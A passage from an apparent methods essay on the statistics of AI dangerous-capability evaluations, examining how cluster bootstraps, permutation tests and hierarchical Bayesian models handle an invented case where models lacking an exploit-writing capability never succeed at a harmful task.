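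Exceptions could be concentrated in a few models in the same way. Suppose 5% of models without the capability have a workaround that succeeds on one attempt in five, and the other 95% never succeed. The mean exception rate is 1%, but the ICC is 0.19, nineteen times the limit from the rule of thumb. Chatfield and Farewell allow for such cases, noting that ICCs can be close to 1 when clusters receive very different treatment. For a safety decision, a few models with a workaround are a more realistic concern than a tiny chance of success spread evenly across all models.

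A better option may be to borrow the variation on the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Chatfield and Farewell found that variation measured this way changes less between common and rare outcomes. A standard deviation of 0.4 on this scale corresponds to an ICC of 0.037 when the average rate is 50%, and 0.015 when it is 10%. An evaluator could measure the spread between models on harmless tasks that the models sometimes solve, then assume the same spread for harmful ones. The evaluator could not check that assumption from the 160 failures, and it would be wrong if one family of models had learned a technique that the others had not.

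The data can't determine the ICC, so the bound should be given for several values. In the beta-binomial model, it ranges from about 2.7% under the rule of thumb to 53% when the ICC is 1. The 53% bound doesn't depend on a borrowed ICC or an assumed distribution. A model's chance of success on one attempt can't be higher than its chance of at least one success in 40, so an upper limit on the average 40-attempt chance also applies to the average single-attempt chance. The bound still requires the four models to be independent draws from the population that the claim covers, which is doubtful when they come from only two families.

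## Do cluster bootstraps and cluster-level tests correct the problem?

The design effect and the beta-binomial bound both require an ICC, which can't be estimated from the 160 failures. Cluster bootstraps and cluster-level permutation tests don't require one. In a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator resamples whole clusters and measures how much the result varies. In a cluster-level permutation test, the evaluator treats each cluster as one observation and shuffles the capability labels.

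### Resampling whole clusters

An ordinary bootstrap uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws runs at random from the data, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the success rate might vary from one evaluation to another. But drawing single runs treats them as independent, so the cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters. For the six models with the capability, it works like this:

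1. Draw six models at random from the six, with replacement.
2. Include all 40 runs of a model each time it comes up.
3. Calculate the success rate in the resulting 240 runs.
4. Repeat these steps, perhaps 10,000 times.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

Suppose the six models succeeded 2, 5, 8, 12, 18 and 27 times, for a total of 72 successes and a rate of 30%. Resampling individual runs gives an interval of about 24% to 36%, while resampling models gives roughly 14% to 48%. The model-level interval is wider because a resample can include the best model three times or leave it out, just as another evaluation might use better or worse models.

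A bootstrap interval accounts only for variation in what the evaluator resamples. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how language models respond to misleading context, resamples 489 clusters of questions with replacement but keeps the same six models throughout. Its intervals therefore describe how those six models might do on other questions of the same kind, but don't cover how other models would do.

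Crossed data need to be resampled along more than one factor. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples 53 groups of results and then the cases within each group, but notes that this is not a full two-way resample of cases that the groups share. The invented example is also crossed, so an evaluator who resampled only the models would be assuming that only its eight tasks matter.

### METR's three-level bootstrap

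METR uses a cluster bootstrap for its time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. For each resample, METR draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and re-estimates the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 10,000 resamples.

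Cluster bootstrap intervals can be very wide. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the removed tasks included a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well. Resampling task families shows this sensitivity, which resampling attempts alone would miss.

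METR calculates these intervals separately for each model and doesn't resample models or scaffolds. That makes sense for a time horizon, which describes one model in one setup. (Kwa and colleagues did resample models when analyzing the long-run trend, where the choice of models affects the forecast.) But a necessity claim also covers untested models. If an evaluator applied METR's procedure to each of the four models without the capability, the intervals wouldn't account for how a fifth such model might differ.

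An evaluator also cannot treat the intervals for different models as independent checks on one another. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in their estimates were highly correlated between models, because an easy selection of tasks raises every model's time horizon.

### Resampling an empty cell

The bootstrap cannot measure the uncertainty in the 160 failures. The evaluator draws four models with replacement, and each contributes 40 failures, so every resample has a success rate of 0% and the 95% interval is 0% to 0%. The interval would be the same if the evaluator drew tasks or families instead, drew a million resamples, or had only one failed run.

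The bootstrap also misstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two rows' success rates. If the evaluator resamples the models in each row separately, the interval for the difference is still 14% to 48%, because the lower row contributes no variation. The interval would be the same if the evaluator had tested only one model without the capability.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small evaluations with known true success rates. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. This must be partly because some samples have no variation, which reduces the bootstrap interval to a single point that misses the true rate. In the paper's main setup, every true rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so ten independent scores are all successes or all failures 18% of the time. For independent questions, the paper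 recommends a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has nonzero width even when there are no successes. In simulations with clustered questions, clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics for evaluations with fewer than 15. The invented evaluation has only ten items if each model counts as one.

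A few successes in the lower row widen the interval but don't make it reliable. Suppose one of the four models succeeded in 3 of its 40 runs and the others in none, so the overall rate without the capability is 3/160, or 1.9%. A resample of four models, drawn with replacement, leaves that model out with probability (3/4)^4, or about 32%.

| Times the resample includes the successful model | Probability | Success rate in the resample |
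|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The 95% interval, 0% to 5.6%, includes zero even though the evaluator has seen three harmful successes, which refute the strict necessity claim if they are genuine. The upper end is also doubtful, because no resample can have a success rate above 7.5%, the rate of the best model tested, even though a fifth model might succeed half the time.

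Adding more models that always fail doesn't move the interval's lower end away from zero. With ten models, a resample would omit the only successful one 35% of the time, and this rises toward 37% as models are added. The interval would exclude zero only if at least three of four models, or four of ten, had produced an exception.

Resampling both rows together can also produce resamples that contain only families with the capability. This happens in one resample in 16 if the evaluator draws four families from the four in the example, and the success rate without the capability is then 0/0. *MisleadQA* treats such rates as undefined, not zero. An evaluator should do the same, because counting them as zero would add apparent evidence for necessity from resamples that don't test it.

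### Shuffling the capability labels

A permutation test can still give a meaningful result when the lower-left cell is empty. The evaluator records only whether each model ever succeeded, then calculates how often randomly assigned capability labels would match those records at least as well as the real labels do.

There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten models get the label "has the capability". Only one gives it to exactly the six models that succeeded, so the model-level p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005. The exact test on single runs gave a p-value of 6.5 × 10^-19. Running the same models more times doesn't change the model-level p-value unless a model that has always failed succeeds.

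The result depends heavily on how many models succeed. Suppose only three of the six capable models had ever succeeded. Any labelling that marked those three as capable would fit the data as well as the real one, and the other three labels could go to any of the remaining seven models. That gives 35 of the 210 possible labellings, so the p-value would be 1/6, even if those three models had succeeded in all 120 of their runs.

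The test assumes that any model could have had any label. But in the invented example, models in the same family always share a label, and most of the 210 labellings would split a family. Shuffling labels between whole families gives only six possibilities, since two of the four families have the capability. The p-value is then 1/6, the lowest this design can produce. If the number of families without the capability stayed at two, the evaluator would need at least five families with it, all of which succeeded, to get a p-value below 0.05.

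Every model also needs a similar opportunity to succeed. In the invented example, each one makes 40 attempts at the same tasks. If the evaluator had given capable models 400 attempts and the others 40, the capable ones would have been more likely to succeed at least once even if the capability made no difference.

A permutation test, like the run-level exact test, can stay significant even when a model succeeds without the capability. If one such model had succeeded here, seven of the 210 labellings would place all six capability labels on successful models, giving a p-value of 0.033.

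### Why a few clusters give misleading errors

Clustered standard errors, which Miller introduced to model evaluation, are too small when there are few clusters. They are calculated from each cluster's distance to the overall average, which tends to be closer to the clusters than the true average is because it is computed from them. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 75% for four clusters and 50% for two.

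The estimated variance is also very imprecise, but the usual multiplier of 1.96 is right only if the variance is known exactly. If cluster averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 81% of the time with four clusters and 60% with two. Statisticians can correct the variance and account for its imprecision by replacing 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution, which is 3.18 for four clusters and 12.7 for two. For the six capable models, the bootstrap interval of roughly 14% to 48% would become about 6% to 54%.

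Cluster-robust standard errors can be too small even with far more clusters than most AI evaluations have. Medical researchers often assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022) say in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* that, without a correction, these standard errors are too small on average when there are fewer than 40 to 50 clusters. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 100 such trials and found that 69% had fewer than 40 clusters. None of the trials that used either of the two main regression methods for clustered data reported a small-sample correction.

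Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap instead. The researcher fits a model in which the treatment has no effect and calculates each observation's residual, the difference between its actual and predicted values. For each cluster, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals. Adding the residuals back to the predictions gives an artificial dataset in which the treatment has no effect but observations in the same cluster still resemble one another. The researcher repeats this many times and checks how often the artificial data show an effect at least as large as the one estimated from the real data.

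Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed this procedure in 2008, and their simulations suggested that it works well with few clusters (Kojevnikov and Song, 2023, *Some Impossibility Results for Inference with Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*). Hagemann (2020), in *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster*, objects that justifying the procedure for a fixed number of clusters requires strong similarity among the clusters.

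The wild bootstrap can give absurd results for an empty cell. Suppose an evaluator uses its simplest form to test whether the four models' success rate is 5%. Every run failed, so every residual is −0.05. The artificial average is as low as the real one only if the coin tosses leave all four clusters unchanged. The probability of that is one in 16, whether the hypothetical rate is 5%, 50% or 0.001%. With five models it would be one in 32, or about 3%, so a test at the 5% level would reject every success rate above zero, however small. The method assumes that results above and below the prediction are equally likely, which is badly wrong when successes are rare.

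### What no method can recover

Some of these difficulties have no statistical solution. Kojevnikov and Song proved that if all the data belong to one large cluster with unknown internal dependence, no test of the average can both limit false positives and become certain to detect a real difference as the data grow. With at least two large clusters, such a test is possible if each cluster's average is approximately normally distributed. Like the t-test above, it can compare the cluster averages without modelling the dependence within each cluster.

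They also showed that researchers can estimate the variance of an average reliably only if every cluster's share of the data becomes negligible, which means the sum of the squared shares must shrink towards zero. If the clusters are four models with equal numbers of runs, that sum stays at 4 × (1/4)^2 = 1/4 however many times the evaluator runs them.

A correlation of only 1/160 between every pair of 160 runs would nearly double the variance of their average. In Kojevnikov and Song's proof, a correlation that shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size never becomes reliably detectable, even as the data grow. Their proofs concern large samples and allow normally distributed outcomes, so they don't apply exactly to 160 pass-or-fail scores, but the single scaffold in the invented example raises the same problem.

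Researchers can sometimes test for an effect with only one treated cluster, such as one state that changed a policy, if they have many comparison clusters. Hagemann's test measures how far the treated cluster's result lies from the average of the comparison clusters, then shrinks that gap by a chosen percentage. It finds an effect only if the reduced gap is still larger than every comparison cluster's gap from the same average in the same direction. Hagemann shows that a one-sided test is possible at the 5% level with 15 comparison clusters and at the 10% level with ten. An ordinary permutation test would need 19 for the 5% level. Hagemann's test needs fewer because it assumes that each cluster's result is approximately normal and limits how much more variable the treated cluster can be.

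An evaluator might use this test with only one model that lacks the capability. Suppose that model always fails, while 15 capable models succeed 30% of the time on average and the weakest of them succeeds 5% of the time. If the single model's result could have up to twice the standard deviation of the others, the evaluator would shrink its gap of 30 percentage points from the average by 58%, to about 13 points. That is smaller than the weakest capable model's 25-point gap, so the test would find no difference. A long series of failures is not unusual when some capable models also fail nearly every time. A success rate of zero also fits the test's assumption of normality poorly.

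### Testing the methods on simulated trials

Thompson and colleagues compared methods for yes-or-no outcomes by simulating medical trials with 8, 12, 20 or 30 clusters, half assigned to the treatment. Clusters averaged 10, 50 or 1,000 people, the outcome affected 10% or 30% of the control group, and the ICC ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. They also varied how unequal the clusters were in size and how outcomes differed between clusters. They simulated each of the 864 combinations 1,000 times, both with and without a treatment effect.

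The simplest method reduces each cluster to one number and compares the two groups with a t-test, giving every cluster equal weight. Mixed models analyse individuals and include a term for each cluster. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) also analyse individuals but use cluster-robust standard errors, which Thompson and colleagues corrected for small samples. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the false positive rate of each method's best version was clearly above or below the intended 5%.

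| Method | Too many false positives (over 6.4%) | Too few false positives (under 3.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight comparison of clusters | 1% | 5% |
| Mixed model | 1% | 42% |
| GEE with corrected errors | 6% | 17% |

The simple comparison thus stayed closest to the intended rate, and it was about as good at detecting real effects. After excluding the smallest clusters with the rarer outcome, the mixed model had on average 2% more power than the simple comparison, and GEE had 3% less. At the highest ICC, the simple comparison had 10% more power than GEE. Thompson and colleagues recommend either the simple comparison or the mixed model for trials with 30 clusters or fewer.

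These results support using models as the units when harmful successes are fairly common, but they don't extend to an empty cell. The rarest outcome in the simulations affected 10% of the control group. Even at that rate, the simple comparison performed poorly when clusters averaged ten people, because some clusters had no events. Its estimates were biased toward no effect, and in 71% of those scenarios its confidence intervals contained the true effect too rarely.

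The difficulty comes from summarising each cluster by its log odds, as Thompson and colleagues did. Log odds are undefined for a cluster with no events, so the researchers added half an event and half a non-event to each cluster. A model with 0 successes in 40 runs would then have odds of 0.5 to 40.5, but with 0 successes in 400 runs its odds would be 0.5 to 400.5. The estimated gap between the two groups would therefore grow as the evaluator repeated the same failures.

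With the uneven successes assumed earlier, this t-test on the ten models gives a p-value of about 0.0007. If the evaluator made ten times as many runs and every model kept the same success rate, the p-value would fall to about 0.00003. A cluster-level test should not count repeated runs as new evidence, but this one does because of the added half-event. The four failing models also have identical log odds, so the test treats such models as if they never varied.

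Thompson and colleagues did not simulate permutation tests, but they mention them among the methods that might perform better. The model-level permutation test has an advantage for these data because the extra runs do not change its p-value.

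## What does a hierarchical model add, and what does it assume?

A hierarchical model can estimate the chance that an eleventh model would succeed without the capability, whereas the permutation test on ten models gives only a p-value. The hierarchical model is a regression with a separate term for each source of variation, and its estimate for each group of runs also uses data from the other groups. It needs more assumptions than the permutation test, and those assumptions largely determine the answer when a cell is empty.

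### The terms of the regression

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the regression works with log-odds, which can take any value. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9 and 1% has −4.6. If p is the chance that a run succeeds, a simple version is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × C + f + u + t + s

C is 1 if the AI model has the capability and 0 if it doesn't. The term a sets the baseline success rate without the capability, and b is how much the capability raises the log-odds of success. The other four terms are adjustments for the run's family, AI model, task and scaffold. The regression assumes that each kind of adjustment comes from its own normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates the standard deviation. Because each run has both a model term and a task term, the regression can handle crossed data.

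*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI (2025), describes regressions of this kind for AI evaluations and provides software for fitting them. It lists model families and scaffolds among the possible sources of variation, but its worked examples include neither. The invented example has information about only some of these terms.

| Term | What the 400 runs can show about it |
|---|---|
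| Baseline (a) | Only that it is low, because every run without the capability failed |
| Capability effect (b) | Only that it is large |
| Family (f) | Almost nothing, because only families A and B had any successes |
| AI model (u) | A rough spread among the six capable models, and none among the other four |
| Task (t) | How hard each of the eight tasks is for capable models |
| Scaffold (s) | Nothing, because there is only one |

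The family row is the most troublesome. Because b compares families A and B with families C and D, its uncertainty depends on how much families differ for other reasons. The only evidence about this variation is the difference between A and B. With two normal draws, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

A fuller version would add a term for each pairing of model and task, since repeated attempts by the same model at one task tend to have the same result. The evaluator could also use the 48 pairings of capable models with tasks to estimate how much this term varies, but would have to assume that it varies by the same amount for models without the capability.

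### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model estimates each AI model's success rate using both its own runs and those of the other AI models in the group. This is called partial pooling, and it is a compromise between estimating each rate separately and giving every AI model the same rate. It moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the AI model has few runs or when the group's success rates are very similar.

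In the uneven results assumed earlier, the six capable models each succeeded in between 2 and 27 of 40 runs. After allowing for chance, their log-odds of success have a spread of about 1.2. The weakest model succeeded in 5% of its runs, and partial pooling raises its estimated success rate to about 8%. If it had succeeded in 20 of 400 runs, also 5%, pooling would raise the estimate only to about 5.3%.

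Pooling also stops the largest group from dominating an average. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. That is a better summary of both, but two domains provide very little information about how Claude would do in a third.

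### When the estimate runs to infinity

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a regression, chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. As calculated earlier, 160 independent failures have a probability of 20% if the success rate is 1%, and 85% if it is 0.1%. At 0.01% the probability is 98%. The fit keeps improving as the rate falls toward zero, so the best value of the baseline a is minus infinity. The capable models' success rate is 30%, so b has to be plus infinity to offset a.

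Statisticians call this problem complete separation when a predictor sorts successes from failures perfectly. The invented data are a slightly milder case, quasi-complete separation, because every run without the capability fails but only some runs with it succeed. The capability estimate is still infinite, and adding terms for models and tasks doesn't make it finite.

Software may stop partway and print a finite number. Suppose it stops when the estimated success rate without the capability reaches one in a billion. The estimate of b would be about 20, with a standard error of about 2,500. The standard test divides the estimate by its standard error, which here leads to a p-value of 0.99, as if the capability made no difference. The exact test on the same runs gave 6.5 × 10^-19. An evaluator who saw only the regression output might dismiss the strong association between the capability and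 success.

### How much the prior decides

Bayesian methods avoid infinite estimates by combining the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible beforehand. But if lower rates always fit the data better, the prior determines how low the estimate goes.

To see this without clustering, suppose the 160 failures are independent runs with one common success rate. Suppose also that the prior for its log-odds is normal and centred on zero, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%. The table gives the most probable log-odds after the 160 failures, converted to a success rate, for three widths of the prior.

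| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.52% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

The same data give estimates that differ by a factor of almost 50. With the narrowest prior, the estimate is even above the 1.9% upper bound from the rule of three. Luettgau and colleagues use a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for overall performance in their coding and reasoning example. This prior puts 95% of its weight on success rates between about 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks but much less so for models that may be unable to do a harmful task at all.

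Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a prior involves judgement, but argue that others can criticise a prior once it is stated. They recommend checking what results the prior predicts before looking at the data. For an empty cell, an evaluator also needs to vary the prior and see how much the answer changes.

In a simulation from *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024), a hierarchical model reaches the right answer largely because its priors already contain it. The simulation compares two systems on three tasks, where system B is truly better, but only on the smallest task. A bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, so it misses B's advantage, while the hierarchical model detects it. However, the model's priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per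 task, compared with 200 real questions on the smallest task, and their expected accuracies are 50% for A and 52.5% for B.

### The typical model and the average model

The prior for the spread between AI models matters as much as the prior for the success rate. Like the ICC, this spread can't be estimated from the 160 failures, so the evaluator has to get it from somewhere else.

The usual assumption is that both rows have the same spread, which here means using the value of 1.2 from the six capable models. The next table gives the results of this assumption and two alternatives. It leaves out tasks and families and, as before, reports the highest rates at which there is still a 5% chance that all 160 runs fail.

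| Spread between models (standard deviation of log-odds) | Upper bound for a typical model | Upper bound for the average over models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 13% |

The bound for the typical model, the one in the middle of the distribution, hardly changes. The average rises sharply because a wide spread includes a few models that succeed often. An evaluator who reported only the typical model would miss most of the risk.

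Some published default priors would hide this problem. In their comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between models a prior with 95% of its weight below 0.2. This does little harm there because they have thousands of answers from each system and want to compare only those two. But using the same prior for the four models that always fail would be close to assuming that their runs are independent.

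### Models that allow a probability of zero

Any finite log-odds correspond to a probability above zero. Log-odds of −10, for example, mean about one success in 22,000 attempts. A logistic regression with finite terms therefore can't represent strict necessity, meaning that the chance of success without the capability is exactly zero. No amount of data would make that claim more probable, because the regression excludes it from the start.

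A mixture model can represent this by dividing the models that lack the capability into a share π that can produce exceptions and a remainder whose chance of success is exactly zero. This is the same π as in the earlier calculation of how many models to test, and strict necessity means π = 0. The Bayesian version gives π = 0 its own prior probability and spreads the rest over positive values.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% probability of strict necessity, and otherwise considers every value of π from 0 to 100% equally likely. If a model that can produce an exception would almost certainly do so within 40 attempts, four failing models raise the probability of necessity to 83%. If such a model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, the probability rises to 66%. It also rises less if the evaluator expects exceptions to be uncommon. If the evaluator's prior for nonzero π averages 5%, and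 exceptions are easy to see, the four models raise the probability only to 55%.

Some evidence suggests that agents' success rates divide in this way. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool-use questions, with about ten attempts per question and 11,650 observations in total. On most questions, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial regression, which lets success rates vary more than an ordinary binomial regression does, was estimated to predict new data more accurately. This supports allowing for large differences in success rates, but it isn't evidence that any rate is exactly zero. A beta distribution can be concentrated near zero without giving zero itself any probability, and ten straight failures are almost as likely at a success rate of 0.1% as at zero.

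The mixture model describes which AI models can succeed, but not why. A conjunctive item response model tries to represent the reason. Ordinary item response models with several skills add them together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In the regression above, lacking exploit-writing might lower the log-odds by 6, but an easy task and a strong model could raise them by 6 again. A conjunctive model multiplies instead:

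chance of success = chance of writing a working exploit × chance of completing the rest of the attack

If the first factor is 1%, success can't be more likely than 1%, however good the model is at everything else. If it is zero, the model never succeeds. A simpler version from educational testing, the DINA model, sorts people by whether they have every skill an item requires. People with all the skills fail only through a slip, and people missing at least one succeed only by guessing. For the simulated server, a "guess" would include getting in some other way, such as with a stolen password, so strict necessity means the guessing rate is zero.

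This fits the meaning of necessity much better than addition does, but we can't tell from the 400 runs which of the two is right, because they include no strong model that can't write exploits. Estimating several skills at once also takes many AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools for item response models under 18,000 simulated conditions, based on six benchmarks. The tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Ten models from four families could easily be too few and have abilities that aren't normally distributed.

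### What tests of the tools cover

Most of the evidence for hierarchical methods in AI evaluation concerns success rates well above zero. Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model for clustered questions, in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. They simulated evaluations with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each. Of the methods they compared, only this model produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as intended for all four numbers of clusters.

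This test was partly circular because the simulated rates came from the same distributions that the model used as its priors, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with overall rates averaging about 17%, 50% and 83%. They report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard methods, but none of these checks tested rates close to zero.

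Their clustered model does at least give an upper bound for the empty cell. If each of the four models without the capability is a cluster of 40 failures, their priors give a 95% upper bound of roughly 30% on the average success rate, compared with 1.8% from their simpler model for independent runs. The higher figure depends heavily on a prior weighted toward strong clustering, with a median ICC of about 0.59. The beta-binomial bound calculated earlier for an ICC of 0.1 was below 5%.

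The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a similar approach for benchmarks. Its report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Milletarì and Kundu draw the same distinction for agents' tasks. Because generalized accuracy is more uncertain, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

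Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, the class that includes the logistic regression above. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. NIST says that the extra precision requires additional assumptions and that the result holds when the statistical model is well specified. An evaluator can check some of those assumptions on a benchmark where the AI models answer many questions correctly and many incorrectly, but not on the lower row of the necessity table, which contains only failures.

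The mixed models can also separate inconsistency between questions from inconsistency between attempts at the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table set and more between attempts on the logic set. An evaluator looking for exceptions would therefore want more table questions, while repeated attempts would be more useful on the logic questions than on the tables.

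### When several models fit equally well

An evaluator cannot always avoid these choices by fitting several statistical models and keeping the one that fits best, even with plenty of successes and failures. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows why by reanalysing METR's time-horizon data. It fits a Bayesian item response model that also estimates how sharply each task separates strong AI models from weak ones, and tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off.

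All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differ by at most about six points, and their calibration is nearly identical. But their forecasts differ widely. The table shows the date each one predicts for AI models to succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person 125 years.

| Shape of growth | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
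| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | Almost never happens | |

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some future date. The data had no information about that date, so the estimate hardly moved from its prior. In a comment, Korenblit describes adding a bend to the straight line in early 2024. When the two versions were compared, the bent one received 64% of the weight, but Korenblit calls this a lean and not a clear win because they fit almost equally well.

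METR has been less worried about its current estimates. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers Bayesian models relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing confidence intervals, though it had not explored them thoroughly. Those intervals are wide and cover only AI models that METR has already tested. Forecasts depend much more on the structure of the statistical model. The estimated growth rate also varies with the data and method. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies an item response model to several benchmarks, finds that time horizons double about every 6 months, while the straight-line version of the reanalysis gives 4.3 months.

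The reanalysis also found a large gap between typical and average cases. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 110 minutes if they are of typical difficulty, but only on tasks of about 5 minutes when success is averaged over all tasks of a given length. METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author first said METR's method measured the typical case, but withdrew this after people who work with METR replied that it was closer to the average. One of them, a statistician who had built a separate Bayesian version, also averaged over tasks but got results for recent models about twice as high as METR's, while the reanalysis's average was far below METR's. According to the comments on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the two analyses probably differ because of how they treat tasks whose human completion times are guesses.

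A necessity claim is also a forecast because it covers AI models that nobody has tested. The logistic, mixture and conjunctive models can all fit 160 failures perfectly or arbitrarily closely, so their fit to the lower row is no reason to prefer one over another.

### Predicting the next model

The predicted chance of an exception in a new AI model is more useful to report than an estimate of b. The prediction has a plain meaning, stays finite when the estimate of b doesn't, and can be compared across statistical models with different terms. The evaluator should report it under several priors so that readers can see how much of it comes from the data.

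The table does this for the share of models without the capability that would succeed at least once in 40 attempts at the eight tasks. It gives the chance that the next such model would do so at three stages: before any testing, after the four models in the invented example have failed, and after 40 models have failed.

| Prior for the share | Before testing | After 4 models | After 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
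| Anything from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Probably small, averaging 5% | 5% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 50% chance of exactly zero, otherwise as in the first row | 25% | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| 50% chance of exactly zero, otherwise as in the second row | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

After four models, the predictions range from 1.9% to 17%, and someone who already expected exceptions to be rare has learned very little. After 40 models, the predictions in the first two rows are close together. Those in the last two rows remain further apart in relative terms, because 40 failing models are stronger evidence that the share is exactly zero when the alternative is any share up to 100% than when the alternative is probably a small share.

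These figures treat every model as an independent draw. If models in the same family always behave alike, the four failing models count as two draws, and the 17% in the first row becomes 25%. Evaluators should therefore state whether they are predicting for a model from a family already tested or from a new one, and which scaffold it will use. For a new scaffold, the regression would have to draw s from a distribution whose spread can't be estimated from the 400 runs, so that part of the prediction would come entirely from the prior.

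## Which evaluation designs give independent evidence of necessity?

An evaluator who wants a lower bound than the 53% from four failing models needs more models that lack the capability. If testing would reveal every possible exception, the earlier formula for the exception share π can be rearranged to give G, the number of independent models required:

G = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − π)

It takes 29 models to get the bound on π below 10% and 59 to get it below 5%. Both bounds require more models if testing can miss an exception, as the table shows for 40 attempts per model.

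| Chance of success per attempt (q) | Chance of seeing an exception the model is capable of | Models for a 10% bound | Models for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enough that none is missed | 100% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 87% | 33 | 68 |
| 1% | 33% | 89 | 180 |

If models in the same family tend to fail together, the evaluator needs 29 or 59 families, which would be hard to find. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* tested 12 leading models, which it groups into six families, and two of them, Gemini and Gemma, come from Google. Even if all six families lacked the capability and none succeeded, the bound would be 39%, or 45% if the two Google families count as one. In practice, some families would have the capability, which would leave fewer to test.

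### What to buy with the next 160 runs

Suppose the evaluator can do another 160 runs without the capability. The table shows what different ways of allocating these runs would achieve, again assuming that an exception would have appeared wherever one was possible.

| Purchase | What the bound describes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight more tasks | Share of tasks that would allow an exception | 31% | 17% |
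| Four more models | Share of models | 53% | 31% |
| Two more families, with two models each | Share of families | 78% | 53% |
| A second scaffold | Share of scaffolds | 95% | 78% |

Adding two new families also adds four new models, which improves two of the bounds for the same number of runs. The best addition depends on the claim. A company that will offer a model only inside its own product may not need to test a second scaffold, but an evaluation needs one to support a claim about attackers who build their own scaffolds. Adding tasks is better when an exception might be possible on only a few of them.

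Extra attempts at the same tasks wouldn't change any figure in the table, because the table assumes that no exception went unseen. They are useful when exceptions may be rare and adding a new model takes a lot of work. Before testing a new model, the evaluator has to get access to it, measure its capability and make it work in the scaffold. If this takes as much work as c runs, and each model makes m attempts, a budget of B runs covers B / (c + m) models. With a dozen or more models, the bound on π is roughly 3 / (G × d), where d is the chance of seeing, in m attempts, an exception that a model is capable of. The best m therefore minimizes (c + m) / d.

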